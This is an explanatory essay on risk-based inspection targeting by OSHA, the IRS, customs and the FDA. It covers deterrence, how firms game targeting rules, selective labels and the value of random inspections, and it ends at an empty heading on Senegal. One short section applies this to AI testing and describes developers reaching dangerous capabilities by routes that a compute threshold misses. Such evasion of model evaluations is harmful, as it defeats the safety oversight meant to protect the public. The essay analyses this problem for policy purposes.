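# Risk-based inspection targeting in regulation and the gaming it invites

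## What risk-based inspection is and what counts as gaming it

Risk-based inspection means choosing whom or what to inspect by predicting where violations or harm are likely, instead of inspecting everyone equally or choosing at random. Customs officers choose containers this way, tax agencies choose returns, and food-safety and labour inspectorates choose kitchens and factories. This selection is called risk-based targeting. An agency's targeting rule is the procedure it follows to decide, from the information it holds, whom or what to inspect.

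Some agencies compute a risk score, a number that ranks firms or taxpayers by predicted violation, harm or yield, and work down the list. Others use a trigger, a stated condition that brings closer scrutiny to anyone who meets it. If an agency visits every plant that holds more than ten tonnes of a certain chemical, ten tonnes is the threshold. Braza and Krafve (2013), in *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections*, written at the US Government Accountability Office, call an inspection strategy rational if it achieves as much compliance as possible with the agency's limited resources. They note that agencies often rely on anecdote and rule of thumb to decide which facilities to inspect first, how often to return and how thoroughly to look.

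People subject to inspection learn something about how the agency chooses whom to inspect, and they adjust. Some fix what is wrong, but others change only what the agency looks at when it chooses, which is called gaming.

### How much of the ground inspectors cover

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace-safety law and publishes figures on its inspections. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* lists more than 8 million worksites, 130 million workers and about 1,850 inspectors, including those in states that run their own programmes. In fiscal year 2025, the federal agency made 30,283 inspections and the states made 38,335, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The combined total equals about 0.9% of 8 million worksites. It is about 0.6% of the 11.6 million worksites counted by the Labor Department's Inspector General, a figure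 quoted in Barab (2026).

Coverage is also shrinking. The number of federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, and OSHA planned 20,855 federal inspections for fiscal year 2026, almost a third fewer than the year before. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, estimates that federal OSHA now has enough staff to inspect each workplace once every 191 years, as reported in Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

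Targeting governs only part of this small number. Inspectors have to respond to complaints, deaths and severe injuries, and OSHA expects such "unprogrammed" visits to make up 70–80% of its federal inspections in fiscal year 2027. That leaves roughly 4,400 to 6,600 visits for which the agency chooses the site itself. The split varies a good deal. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025) counts 17,170 programmed OSHA inspections in fiscal year 2024, about half of that year's federal total. In Maryland, which runs its own programme, the share was 73% in fiscal year 2025. When staff numbers fall and severe injuries continue, the agency cuts the visits it could have planned.

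Tax audits are rarer still. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audited 0.3% of individual returns for tax year 2021, the most recent year for which the legal time limit has run out. The rate was 6.6% for people with incomes of $10 million or more, so audits are heavily targeted. Across tax years 2015 to 2023, the IRS had examined 0.36% of individual returns by the end of fiscal year 2025, though it is still opening audits for the later years. Tax audits are declining too. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, as reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

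### Finding violations and deterring them

An inspector who visits a factory may find an unguarded machine and have the owner fix it. The prospect of an inspection may also have led a dozen other owners to fix theirs beforehand. Agencies want both results, but a targeting rule that is very good at getting hazards fixed through inspections can be bad at getting owners to fix them beforehand.

The usual measure of success at finding things is the hit rate, the share of inspections that turn up a violation. Hit rates tend to be high. Maryland Occupational Safety and Health's *FY 2025 State OSHA Annual Report (SOAR)* gives a figure of more than 85%. Of the 498,386 audits of individual returns for 2021 that the IRS had closed, 65,979 ended with no change to the return, which works out at a hit rate of about 87%. (That is slightly generous, since some audits end with a refund to the taxpayer.)

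A hit rate of 87% is hard to interpret on its own, because it could come from an excellent targeting rule or from a population in which nearly everyone has something wrong. Hit rates are also a poor guide to how much an inspection is worth. In an example from the blog Conversable Economist, nine of ten audits of very rich taxpayers find nothing and the tenth brings in $500,000. An auditor who wanted a high hit rate would avoid these taxpayers. The IRS tables for 2021 show a milder version of this pattern. Audits of returns claiming the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, led to a change 81% of the time and to an average of about $5,500 in recommended extra tax. For incomes of $10 million or more, only 57% of audits led to a change, but the average was about $175,000. This comparison doesn't settle whom to audit, since audits of the rich surely cost more and recommended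 tax may not all be collected, but it does show that choosing the group with the higher hit rate would be a mistake if the aim were revenue per audit.

Deterrence is compliance that comes from the prospect of being inspected, whether or not an inspector arrives. Blanc (2016), in *From chasing violations to managing risks*, observes that the main reason people give for having inspections is to increase compliance. On that view, finding violations is a means to compliance, and an agency could in principle do its job perfectly while finding none.

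### The break-even probability

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. An offender in Becker's model weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Applied to inspection, the sum is short. Let s be what a firm saves by violating a rule, F the cost to it of getting caught, and p the probability of an inspection. A firm that cares only about money complies when

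p × F > s, or equivalently p > s / F.

If violating saves a firm 10,000 and getting caught costs it 100,000, the break-even probability of inspection is 10,000 / 100,000, or 10%. Below that, the firm does better by violating. This assumes that inspectors always notice the violation. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of getting caught is half the chance of a visit, so the break-even probability of inspection doubles to 20%.

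At a 0.9% chance of inspection a year, the cost of getting caught would have to be well over a hundred times the annual saving before a purely money-minded firm complied. But 0.9% is an average, and violators face a higher chance because dangerous workplaces produce injuries and angry employees, both of which bring inspectors. In tax, the audit is only one of several checks. The IRS received 4.5 billion reports from employers, banks and other third parties in fiscal year 2025, and by matching such reports against returns it closed another 987,460 cases, about twice the number of audits. Someone who hides wages that an employer has already reported runs a far greater risk than 0.3%. People also obey laws for reasons unrelated to p or F, such as believing the law is legitimate, as the psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law*. So the break-even probability is best used to describe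 firms that are tempted to break the rules, and to predict whether their compliance will rise or fall when the chance of a visit changes.

This reading explains how targeting can backfire. Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms and can make 120 visits a year. The figures above apply to 900 of the firms. The other 100 each save 200,000 by violating, which is more than getting caught would cost them, so no inspection schedule will make them comply. If the agency chooses firms at random, each has a 12% chance of a visit. The 900 comply and the 100 don't, so about one visit in ten finds a violation.

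Now the agency builds an excellent risk score and uses it to identify the 100 persistent violators. It visits each of them every year and spreads its remaining 20 visits across the other 900 firms. Those firms work out that their chance of a visit has dropped to about 2%, and they stop complying. The hit rate rises from 10% to 100% because every firm is now breaking the law, up from 100 firms to 1,000.

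This is an extreme case, and it depends on the 900 knowing that they are off the list. It also assumes that the agency had enough visits for a lottery to deter anyone. With 60 visits, a lottery would give each firm a 6% chance of inspection, and nobody would comply. If the agency instead told 500 of the 900 that all 60 visits would go to them, those 500 would each face a 12% chance, which is above break-even. Having too few visits for a lottery to work seems the more realistic situation at the coverage levels OSHA and the IRS actually have. Inspections spread evenly would deter very little, so some concentration is needed for deterrence as well as for finding violations. But the agency must not let a large group become certain that nobody is coming, so it should keep some random inspections, which Conversable Economist describes as keeping firms a little on their toes.

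### Four ways to respond to a targeting rule

Once a firm knows or guesses how an agency chooses which firms to inspect, it has roughly four options. Suppose an agency ranks factories by how many working days their employees lose to injury.

A factory owner might make the plant safer only to avoid an inspection. If the owner puts a guard on a press that has been breaking workers' wrists, fewer wrists break, the count of lost days falls, and the inspectors go elsewhere. The agency should welcome this, whatever the motive, because the improvement is real. Inspections can also make workplaces safer. Randomly assigned OSHA inspections cut injuries by 9%, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*.

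A firm can also change the measured quantity without reducing the risk. For example, an employee breaks a wrist in an unguarded press on Monday, and on Tuesday the manager has them come in and sit at a desk. The factory can truthfully report that it lost no working days, even though the press still has no guard.

Or the factory can change the record, by leaving the injury out of its log or by not sending a log at all. It is more likely to get away with this if the agency doesn't know whose logs to expect, as is sometimes the case at OSHA. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace-health professionals, relays a finding by the Labor Department's Inspector General that OSHA could not tell whether certain establishments met the criteria for mandatory injury reporting, and so could not cite those that didn't report. According to the AFL-CIO report summarised by Georgetown University, under-reporting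 is widespread and the true toll in private industry is 5.0 to 7.5 million injuries and illnesses a year. Some of this under-reporting is unrelated to avoiding inspectors, since workers have their own reasons for not reporting an injury.

The last option is to avoid being covered by the rule. Congress forbids OSHA to spend money on most enforcement at employers with ten or fewer employees in industries whose injury rates are below the national average. Inspectors may still respond to complaints, imminent dangers, health hazards and serious accidents, but they can't make routine safety visits. An owner with fourteen employees in such an industry might divide the business into two companies of seven, on the same floor with the same machines. Whether OSHA would accept the division is a separate legal question, but if it did, the workers would be as likely to get hurt as before.

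Gaming means changing the data the targeting rule uses to avoid scrutiny, without reducing the risk the agency set out to track. The desk job, the missing log entry and the paper division all qualify, but the press guard doesn't. Gaming isn't always illegal. Falsifying a log is an offence, while giving an injured employee desk work may be legal, or even kind, yet both can leave the agency with the same wrong picture of the factory.

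The definition also means that nobody can identify gaming from the form of the response alone. A firm that cuts its stock of a dangerous chemical from eleven tonnes to nine, to get below a ten-tonne threshold, has probably made a leak somewhat less harmful, but not if it keeps the other two tonnes in a lorry outside the gate. Some cases depend on whose risk the agency had in mind. A manufacturer that contracts out its most dangerous process has made its own site safer, but the danger to workers in the region as a whole may be no lower, or higher if the contractor is careless. Classifying a response therefore requires a measure of risk that is independent of the quantity in the rule, and agencies often adopted that quantity because they had no such measure.

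### The same problem in AI testing

Regulators and developers who want to know how dangerous an AI model is face a shortage of skilled people and time much like OSHA's. Experts are needed for intensive testing, such as establishing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and automated screening can't fully replace them. Much of the choice about which models to test intensively is therefore based on public triggers. The best known is a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers know the threshold before training starts and can plan around it. A developer that responds by building a model less capable of harm has made a real improvement, but one that reaches the same capabilities by a route the count of operations leaves out avoids the intensive tests without reducing the risk. This problem is worse than in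 workplace inspection because OSHA's rules apply to millions of employers, most of whom have never read them, while an AI trigger applies to a small number of developers with the resources to study every line.

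## Choosing what the inspections should find or prevent

An agency that wants to target inspections by risk must first define risk. It could send inspectors to the firms most likely to be breaking a rule, to those where it expects the most harm, or to those where a visit would prevent the most harm. The last two criteria can lead it to visit different firms.

### Three firms and one visit

Suppose an agency has one visit to spend and three invented firms to choose from.

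| Firm | Chance that a visit finds a violation | Serious injuries expected over five years without a visit | The same with a visit | Injuries averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 95% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Foundry | 50% | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Furniture maker | 70% | 12 | 8 | 4 |

A warehouse has let its paperwork lapse, so an inspector would almost certainly find a violation, but few people get hurt there. Many people get hurt at a foundry, mostly through heavy lifting that the safety rules hardly cover, so a visit would change little. A furniture maker has taken the guards off its saws to save time and would put them back if an inspector insisted. An agency that wants most of its inspections to find violations would visit the warehouse, and one that ranks firms by predicted injuries would visit the foundry. Only an agency that ranks firms by how many injuries an inspection would prevent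 would visit the furniture maker.

The harm an inspection averts is the number of injuries a firm would have without it minus the number it would have with it. Nobody observes both numbers for the same firm. An agency can estimate the chance of a violation from its old inspection reports, and expected injuries from injury logs. To estimate averted injuries, it has to compare firms it inspected with similar firms it didn't, but there are usually no similar firms because it inspected the ones that looked worse.

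The distinction matters less if a visit cuts injuries by the same fraction, r, everywhere. Averted harm is then r × Y(0), so ranking firms by predicted injuries gives the same order as ranking them by averted injuries. The table gives two different answers only because r is 3% at the foundry and 33% at the furniture maker. There is some evidence that real firms vary in this way. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection, and that plants in industries where cutting pollution is cheap responded more strongly. An agency would need data to tell how much this variation would change its choice of targets.

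### The lottery inside OSHA's targeting programme

The best data come from Site-Specific Targeting, a programme that OSHA ran from 1999 to 2014. Every year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries, and used their reported injury rates to make two lists. The primary list held the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates, and the secondary list held the next 7,000. Each list was based on injuries from two years earlier.

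Most local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their list. An office entered the number of inspections it expected to manage, and OSHA's software drew that many workplaces at random. If the office finished early, the software drew more. OSHA did this to share out scarce inspectors, but the workplaces that weren't drawn also formed a control group.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lottery to measure the effect of an inspection. Their sample covers the lists for 2001 to 2010 in the states that federal OSHA regulates directly. It has 6,977 cases in which the software chose a workplace and 9,164 in which it didn't. A workplace counts as a separate case each year it appeared on a list. They estimate that an inspection reduces serious injuries, meaning those that keep a worker away from work for at least a day,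 by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their valuation of this benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, some 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

The size of the effect is less certain than those figures suggest. Four years after the year of the list, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces selected in the lottery and 28% of those not selected. Comparing the two groups directly gives a fall in injuries of about 3.5%, which is just statistically significant at the usual threshold. The 9% figure is an estimate of the effect of an inspection itself, adjusted for selected workplaces that were not inspected and unselected ones that were. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the trial, preferred the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, which did not adjust for the unselected workplaces that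 OSHA inspected later. In that analysis, an inspection prevented 0.8 injuries, or 4%, with a p-value of 0.07, and the foundation called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

Other evidence supports an effect of some size. Johnson and colleagues also compared workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on a list with those just below it, and found about 7% fewer serious injuries above the line in the following year. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used the same cut-offs and also found a fall in the first year, but nothing in later years. If they are right about the later years, 2.4 injuries is too high. Even 0.8 would make the visits a bargain for the public, though. Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so 0.8 of one is worth around $43,000, and Arnold Ventures gives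 the cost of an inspection as $3,400. (Neither figure counts what employers spend on fixing the hazards.)

### Would better targeting have prevented more injuries?

Johnson and colleagues then asked what the same number of inspections could have achieved at other workplaces on the lists. They randomly split the lottery sample into two halves. On one half, they trained a model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have if nobody inspected it, and another to estimate how much an inspection would change that number. They used each model to rank the workplaces in the other half. Among the workplaces at the top of each ranking, they compared those the lottery had chosen with those it hadn't. They repeated this 250 times with new splits and took the median result.

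Choosing the workplaces where inspections had the largest estimated effects would have averted 2.2 times as many injuries as the real programme did. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, and choosing those with the most injuries over the previous four years, which requires no machine learning, would have averted 1.9 times as many. The researchers wrote in The Regulatory Review that the best of these rules would have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over the decade, with a social value of up to $850 million.

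So about three quarters of the improvement came from using a longer record. Conversable Economist gives a good reason, which is that injury rates vary from year to year, and a list based on a single year can include a firm that had one bad episode in twenty years and fixed the problem long ago. Workplace size probably matters too. OSHA's lists ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the models predicted the number of injuries. Using the number favours large workplaces, where the same percentage cut prevents more injuries.

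More surprisingly, predicting the effect of a visit added little to predicting injuries. In a separate check on the lists for 2007 to 2010, the ranking by predicted injuries did slightly better. The workplaces at its top had 0.8 to 1.0 fewer injuries a year when the lottery chose them, against 0.6 to 0.7 for the ranking by estimated effect, though the difference is well within the margins of error. Perhaps r doesn't vary much among workplaces of this kind, or perhaps it varies but the model couldn't detect it. The model predicted injuries very well, explaining about 70% of the variation, but an estimated effect is the difference between two predictions and inherits the errors of both. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, an agency in OSHA's position can use a good prediction of harm as a decent stand-in for averted harm, and the prediction is much easier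 to check.

That advice has a large limitation. Every workplace in the exercise was already on one of OSHA's lists, so the exercise can't show what inspectors would have achieved at workplaces that reported few injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* says that targeting by injury rate alone leads OSHA to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that comply fully despite their high injury rates. Such targeting also misses firms that under-report injuries and firms whose dangerous conditions haven't badly hurt anyone yet.

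Johnson and colleagues also applied their estimates beyond the lottery sample to the rest of the lists, including workplaces in offices that inspected nearly everyone or nearly no one. They could check their injury predictions on those workplaces, and the predictions were just as accurate there. They could not check the estimated effects, because there is no observed effect to compare them with.

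The researchers also couldn't observe how employers would respond to a targeting rule that OSHA never used, but they did look for a response to the old one. A workplace just above a cut-off was about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than one just below. Yet among workplaces that weren't inspected, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries the next year than those below it. Reported injury rates didn't bunch below the cut-off either. The researchers conclude that changing the targeting rule would have little effect on workplaces that OSHA doesn't inspect.

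This probably wouldn't hold for a rule that employers understood. OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed every year, so employers could hardly respond to the threat of inspection. A rule based on four years of injuries would be harder to manipulate by altering one year's records, but it would also be easier to predict. The factor of two assumes that no employer tries to manipulate the rule.

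### Extra inspections in Gujarat

OSHA's lottery drew from workplaces that had already reported injury rates several times the national average. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested selection closer to pure chance. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, whose inspectors had until then largely decided for themselves which plants to visit.

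J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive more inspections. Each of these plants was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three extra visits over the year. The regulator did not choose which plants received these visits. The number of inspections more than doubled, but the plants' compliance rose only slightly.

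The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. That matters because the regulator's strongest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its power, are too costly to use on everyone. A visit to a plant slightly over the limit often has no consequences.

Duflo and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing plants at random, so they built a model of a regulator that has a rough signal of how dirty each plant is and sends its inspectors accordingly, and fitted it to the experiment. In the fitted model, half the plants get less than one discretionary visit a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. The same number of inspections reduces pollution three times as much when the regulator chooses the plants as when a lottery does.

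The threefold figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model being roughly right about how plants respond. But the weak effect of the extra visits was measured in an experiment, and it counts against taking discretion away from inspectors just because they might abuse it. Choosing plants by lottery made no use of what these inspectors knew about them. Kang and Silveira, two economists who studied penalties for polluters, similarly conclude that stopping regulators from tailoring penalties would raise the cost of enforcement and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm.

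This evidence doesn't show that inspectors' judgement is the best available targeting rule. Duflo and colleagues compared it with a lottery, and a statistical model with good data might well beat both. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

### What a tax audit is for

The IRS has used several aims at once in its audits, even though tax agencies can measure what an audit brings in, which should make choosing an aim easier. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) examines how one IRS division plans its audits of refundable credits, which are tax benefits paid even to people who owe no tax. The division's planning tool weighs the money an audit protects or brings in, the share of audits that end without a change to the return, the time an audit takes, and the share of taxpayers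 who answer audit letters.

The share of audits that end without a change is one minus the hit rate. The IRS tries to keep it low, partly to spare honest taxpayers an audit. But the division also counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer never replies. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits that its main automated system selected closed for this reason. IRS officials concede that some of those taxpayers were probably entitled to the money, but say that past research didn't suggest a large number. Because the division uses the results of old audits to plan new ones, it can end up selecting people who don't reply over people who break the rules. IRS research has found that Black taxpayers are more likely than others not to respond, so this bias could affect them disproportionately.

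GAO recommended calculating the figure without unanswered audits and similar defaults, and judging the selection system by more than one measure. It pointed to a pilot in which the IRS used revenue as a measure, which reflects how much non-compliance there is as well as whether there is any. The IRS agreed. Changing the aim might not change the audits much. Officials told GAO that a plan built only to protect revenue looks similar to one built to keep audits short.

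The aim makes a bigger difference across the whole income range. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) covers about 710,000 in-person audits of returns for 2010 to 2014, and uses IRS accounts that include overheads such as rent and management. An audit of someone in the bottom half of the income distribution cost $5,218 on average and raised $0.96 for every dollar spent. An audit of someone in the top 0.1% cost $15,170 on average but raised $6.29 per dollar. On these figures, the IRS loses money by auditing people with below-median incomes, even if it finds many errors.

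Audits also raise revenue in later years, because people who have been audited pay more tax afterwards. Boning and colleagues measured this effect by following taxpayers whom the IRS had picked at random for research audits. The extra payments lasted for all 14 years in the data and were worth 3.2 times what the audit itself raised. The researchers also estimated the cost of adding audits to the existing programme, which is lower than the average cost because some overheads are fixed. Using this lower cost and counting the later payments, they estimate that an extra dollar spent on audits returns about $5 for taxpayers in the bottom half by income and almost $13 for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

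Audits of high earners still return the most, but audits that had seemed not to cover their costs now return several times what they cost. For the top 0.1% the return would be $36 if the same multiplier applied, though the estimates for the top 1% are too imprecise to confirm that it does. The study excludes audits by post, which the IRS uses to check most claims for refundable credits, and it doesn't measure whether an audit makes other taxpayers more honest.

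Revenue isn't the only public interest either, since an audit takes the taxpayer's time, causes worry and often means paying an accountant. Boning and colleagues count these burdens along with the tax itself, and estimate that each net dollar raised costs taxpayers $1.40 in the bottom half of the income distribution and $1.13 between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

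## Building the risk score

An agency builds a risk score from past inspections. For each one, it needs the facts it held beforehand and a record of what the inspector found. The statistics are fairly routine, but it is hard to get a set of cases that represents everyone the agency oversees, and most agencies don't have one. The IRS has one, at least for individual tax returns.

### Random audits and the IRS formula

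Since around 1970, the IRS has scored individual returns with a formula called the discriminant function, or DIF. The formula's training data come from the National Research Program, in which the IRS audits randomly selected returns to measure how well people comply. In one year it selected 13,449 of about 145 million returns for these audits, according to GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015). Staff can drop a return from the sample for reasons such as a death or a natural disaster, but not because it looks honest. Dropping honest-looking returns would skew the sample toward suspicious ones, so it would no longer represent the country.

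The IRS sorts returns into classes by income and by whether they report business or farm receipts, and gives each class its own formula. A large travel deduction is ordinary for a self-employed sales agent and odd for a nurse, so one formula for both would work badly. Within a class, analysts divide the research audits into returns that needed a substantial change in tax and returns that didn't. They then look for the weighted sum of items on the return that best separates the two groups. In the textbook version of the method, the score is

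score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each x is an amount or ratio taken from the return and each w is its weight. An item gets a large weight if it differs a lot between the two groups compared with how much it varies inside each of them. The IRS keeps the actual items and weights secret. Once it has the weights, it can score every return in the class by computer, including the millions that nobody will ever audit.

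A high score doesn't lead straight to an audit. In fiscal year 2013, 1,552,714 individual returns scored above the DIF cut-off. Experienced staff reviewed 151,836 of them, about one in ten, to judge whether an audit was worthwhile and which parts of the return it should cover. They rejected fewer than a tenth of these and forwarded 138,886 to managers in the field, who selected 77,446 for audit. Much of this 44% reduction may have little to do with merit, since the IRS deliberately reviews more returns than it can audit so that auditors always have work ready.

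Safeguards against abuse include a ban on auditing a return you reviewed yourself and a manager's recheck of about 10% of reviews. But GAO found that managers who dropped a DIF return had to stamp the file but didn't have to record a reason. Recording reasons would improve accountability and help the IRS improve the formula by showing why experienced people disagreed with it.

DIF returns made up just over 22% of the field audits that the small-business division closed in fiscal year 2014. The formula influenced more audits than that, because about half of the audits came from leads found in other audits, and many of those leads began with a DIF return.

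Scores also go out of date. The IRS uses the research audits to update DIF, but it has updated some of its other systems less often. In the system that selects refundable credit claims for audit, GAO found risk scores unchanged since 2001, some of which differed by the taxpayer's sex. IRS researchers have named outdated models, along with poor data on where children live and who their relatives are, as possible causes of Black taxpayers' higher audit rates.

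### Green, yellow and red at customs

Customs officers have far less time than tax auditors, because the goods are sitting on a dock. An importer files an electronic declaration listing the type of goods, their origin and value, and the companies involved. Software then assigns the declaration to a channel. Green usually means that customs releases the goods without a check, yellow that an officer examines the documents, and red that somebody opens the container. Many countries also have a blue channel, in which the goods leave at once and auditors may go through the importer's books later. ASYCUDA, a customs system developed by the UN's trade and development body and used in about 100 countries, works this way.

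The software usually combines several selection methods. Officers write some rules themselves, such as sending all used clothing from a certain port to red. Other declarations collect points, for example because the importer has been caught before, the duty on the product is high enough to tempt importers to misdeclare it, or the declared price is far below the usual one. A declaration with enough points goes to yellow, and one with still more goes to red. A small random share goes to red regardless of score.

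Having two kinds of check saves labour, but they catch different things. An officer reading the documents may notice that an invoice doesn't match the packing list, but won't find cigarettes behind a wall of floor tiles. A yellow-channel declaration that passes its check is therefore weak evidence that the shipment was honest, and an agency that trains a score on such results should treat them differently from red-channel ones. Even a red-channel result depends on the officer. If an importer pays one to write "no discrepancy", the importer's next shipment gets a lower score. (In Madagascar, staff also manipulated the step that assigns declarations to inspectors.)

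A good score can greatly reduce the number of inspections while catching somewhat more fraud. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* reports that, under an algorithm designed for customs in Paraguay, the share of inspected shipments found to be fraudulent rises from 18% to 73%, while the number of full inspections falls by about 70%. Out of every 100 inspections under the old system, 18 found fraud. Under the new one there would be 30 inspections, and about 22 would find it. The algorithm would therefore catch roughly a fifth more fraud, but most of the benefit would go to honest importers, who would face far fewer inspections.

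### PREDICT and imported food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for most food imported into the United States but physically examines only about 1% of it. The FDA uses a system called PREDICT to choose that 1%. PREDICT screens every import line (each product in a shipment).

DIF scores what one taxpayer wrote on one form, whereas PREDICT scores a product together with the companies that made, shipped and bought it. Some of the score reflects the food itself, since raw oysters are more dangerous than crackers. More comes from earlier examinations and laboratory samples of the same product, inspections of the factory, and the importer's record. The system also looks for oddities in the paperwork and can account for outside events, such as a flood or a disease outbreak in the region where the food was grown. It checks some facts against FDA databases, including whether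 a canning factory has filed the details of its heating process.

If the score is low and the facts check out, the system can release the line without anybody looking at it. Otherwise the line goes to a reviewer, who can let it through, ask for documents, or send an investigator to examine the food or take a sample.

Much of PREDICT consists of rules written by FDA staff, who can change them quickly. If a river floods a spinach-growing region, they can raise the scores of its spinach at once, while a formula like DIF reflects a new kind of cheating only after auditors have found enough of it. But nobody can tell whether the staff chose the right number of points for each factor without also testing food that scored low. And a clean laboratory result covers only the substances tested for. In 2007, thousands of American pets fell ill or died after eating food that contained wheat gluten laced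 with melamine, an industrial chemical that nobody had been looking for in food.

### Learning only from past inspections

The melamine case illustrates a general problem. An agency knows the outcome only for the cases it inspected. If it trains its risk score on those cases, uses the score to choose the next ones, and retrains on the results, the score can be wrong about the cases it doesn't inspect for years without the agency finding out.

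Suppose an agency oversees 100,000 firms, of which 5% violate a rule, and can make 1,000 inspections a year. Choosing firms at random would find about 50 violators, while using a risk score with a 25% hit rate would find 250.

Suppose 500 firms now start breaking the law in a new way. They look low-risk on the facts the score uses, so the agency never visits them. Next year's training data therefore contain no examples of the new violation, and the new score ranks those firms as low as the old one did. The hit rate stays at 25%, so nothing in the agency's statistics looks wrong.

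Random inspections can break this circle, but it takes a fair number. The 500 firms are 0.5% of the total, so each random inspection has a 99.5% chance of missing them all. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the agency needs n inspections such that

1 − 0.995ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≈ 598.

(A shortcut for rare events is to divide 3 by the share of violators, which here gives 3 / 0.005 = 600.) Even then, the agency can expect to inspect only about three of the 500 firms. That might be enough for an alert inspector to recognise a new scheme and look for more, but it is far too few to train a score.

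If the agency made all 600 random inspections in a single year, it would have only 400 left for the score, and its finds would drop from 250 to about 130. It could instead make 120 random inspections a year for five years. Each year, the remaining 880 visits would find about 220 violators and the random ones about 6, which is about 24 fewer than the original 250. The true loss is probably a little smaller, because the agency would give up the visits at the bottom of the score's list, where the hit rate is below average. An agency can therefore get a decent chance of noticing its own blind spot by giving up about a tenth of its finds, but it may have to wait five years. Random inspections can also deter violations, which is a separate reason to make them.

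Past inspections can also mislead when people chose which sites to inspect. Suppose an inspector walks past a restaurant, smells something rotten, goes in and finds a serious violation. The database records the violation, the restaurant's forty seats and its clean history, but not the smell. A model trained on many such records will rate forty-seat restaurants with clean histories as high risk, and send inspectors to ones that smell fine. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It tends to make a model look more accurate on past inspections than it would be in use, because inspectors chose those restaurants partly on signs that are missing from the data.

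### Italian audits, replayed

Most tax agencies have no equivalent of the National Research Program. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues found a partial way around the missing outcomes in Italy. The Italian tax agency has five years to audit a return, and audits only about 2% of those filed by sole proprietors, some in the first three years and others in the fourth or fifth. A return audited in year five was already available in year two, with the same figures. So for returns audited late, the researchers could tell what the agency would have found if it had chosen them earlier.

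They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 161,940 audited returns for 2007 to 2009, using about 250 facts about each taxpayer. They tested it on another 40,553. It explained only 13% of the variation in detected evasion, far less than the 70% that Johnson and colleagues achieved for workplace injuries. But it was good at identifying audits that weren't worth doing. If the agency had skipped the 10% of early audits with the lowest predictions, it would have missed 3.1% of the evasion it detected. The 9% of audits with the lowest expected recovery brought in less than the €1,700 or so that an audit costs.

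Deciding how to use the freed time is harder. Battaglini and colleagues tried several options, each replacing the worst 10% of early audits with the same number of other audits.

| Replacement for the worst 10% of early audits | Change in evasion detected | Change in evasion recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of average yield | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| The most promising of the later audits | +39% | +29% |
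| The most promising of all returns, including those never audited | +83% | +65% |

The last row uses the model's own prediction as the result of each audit that never happened, and the researchers call it speculative.

The 39% is much better supported, because every audit behind it took place, but it also needs care. The later audits stand in for high-yield returns that the agency overlooked, although the agency did eventually audit them. If it had audited them earlier, it would have needed other audits to replace them in years four and five, and the gain over the full five years would depend on the yield of those replacements. With average yields, the gain would be the 6.5% in the first row. The larger figure therefore assumes that plenty of equally high-yield returns remain among those that nobody audited. This is plausible when the agency audits only one return in fifty, but the data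 can't show it. Human auditors also picked all the later audits, so the model was choosing from a list that people had already filtered.

When the researchers allowed replacements only from the same tenth of the income distribution, the gain in detected evasion fell from 39% to 18%, so about half of it came from moving audits between income groups. The choice of what to predict also mattered. A model built to predict detected evasion raised recovered evasion by only 10%, because many large evaders appeal, go bankrupt or don't pay. Lacoste and Farooq (2025) go further in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, using tax returns from Pakistan to estimate the immediate revenue from auditing each taxpayer, the audit's effect on later revenue and its cost.

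### Inspectors against a score in Senegal

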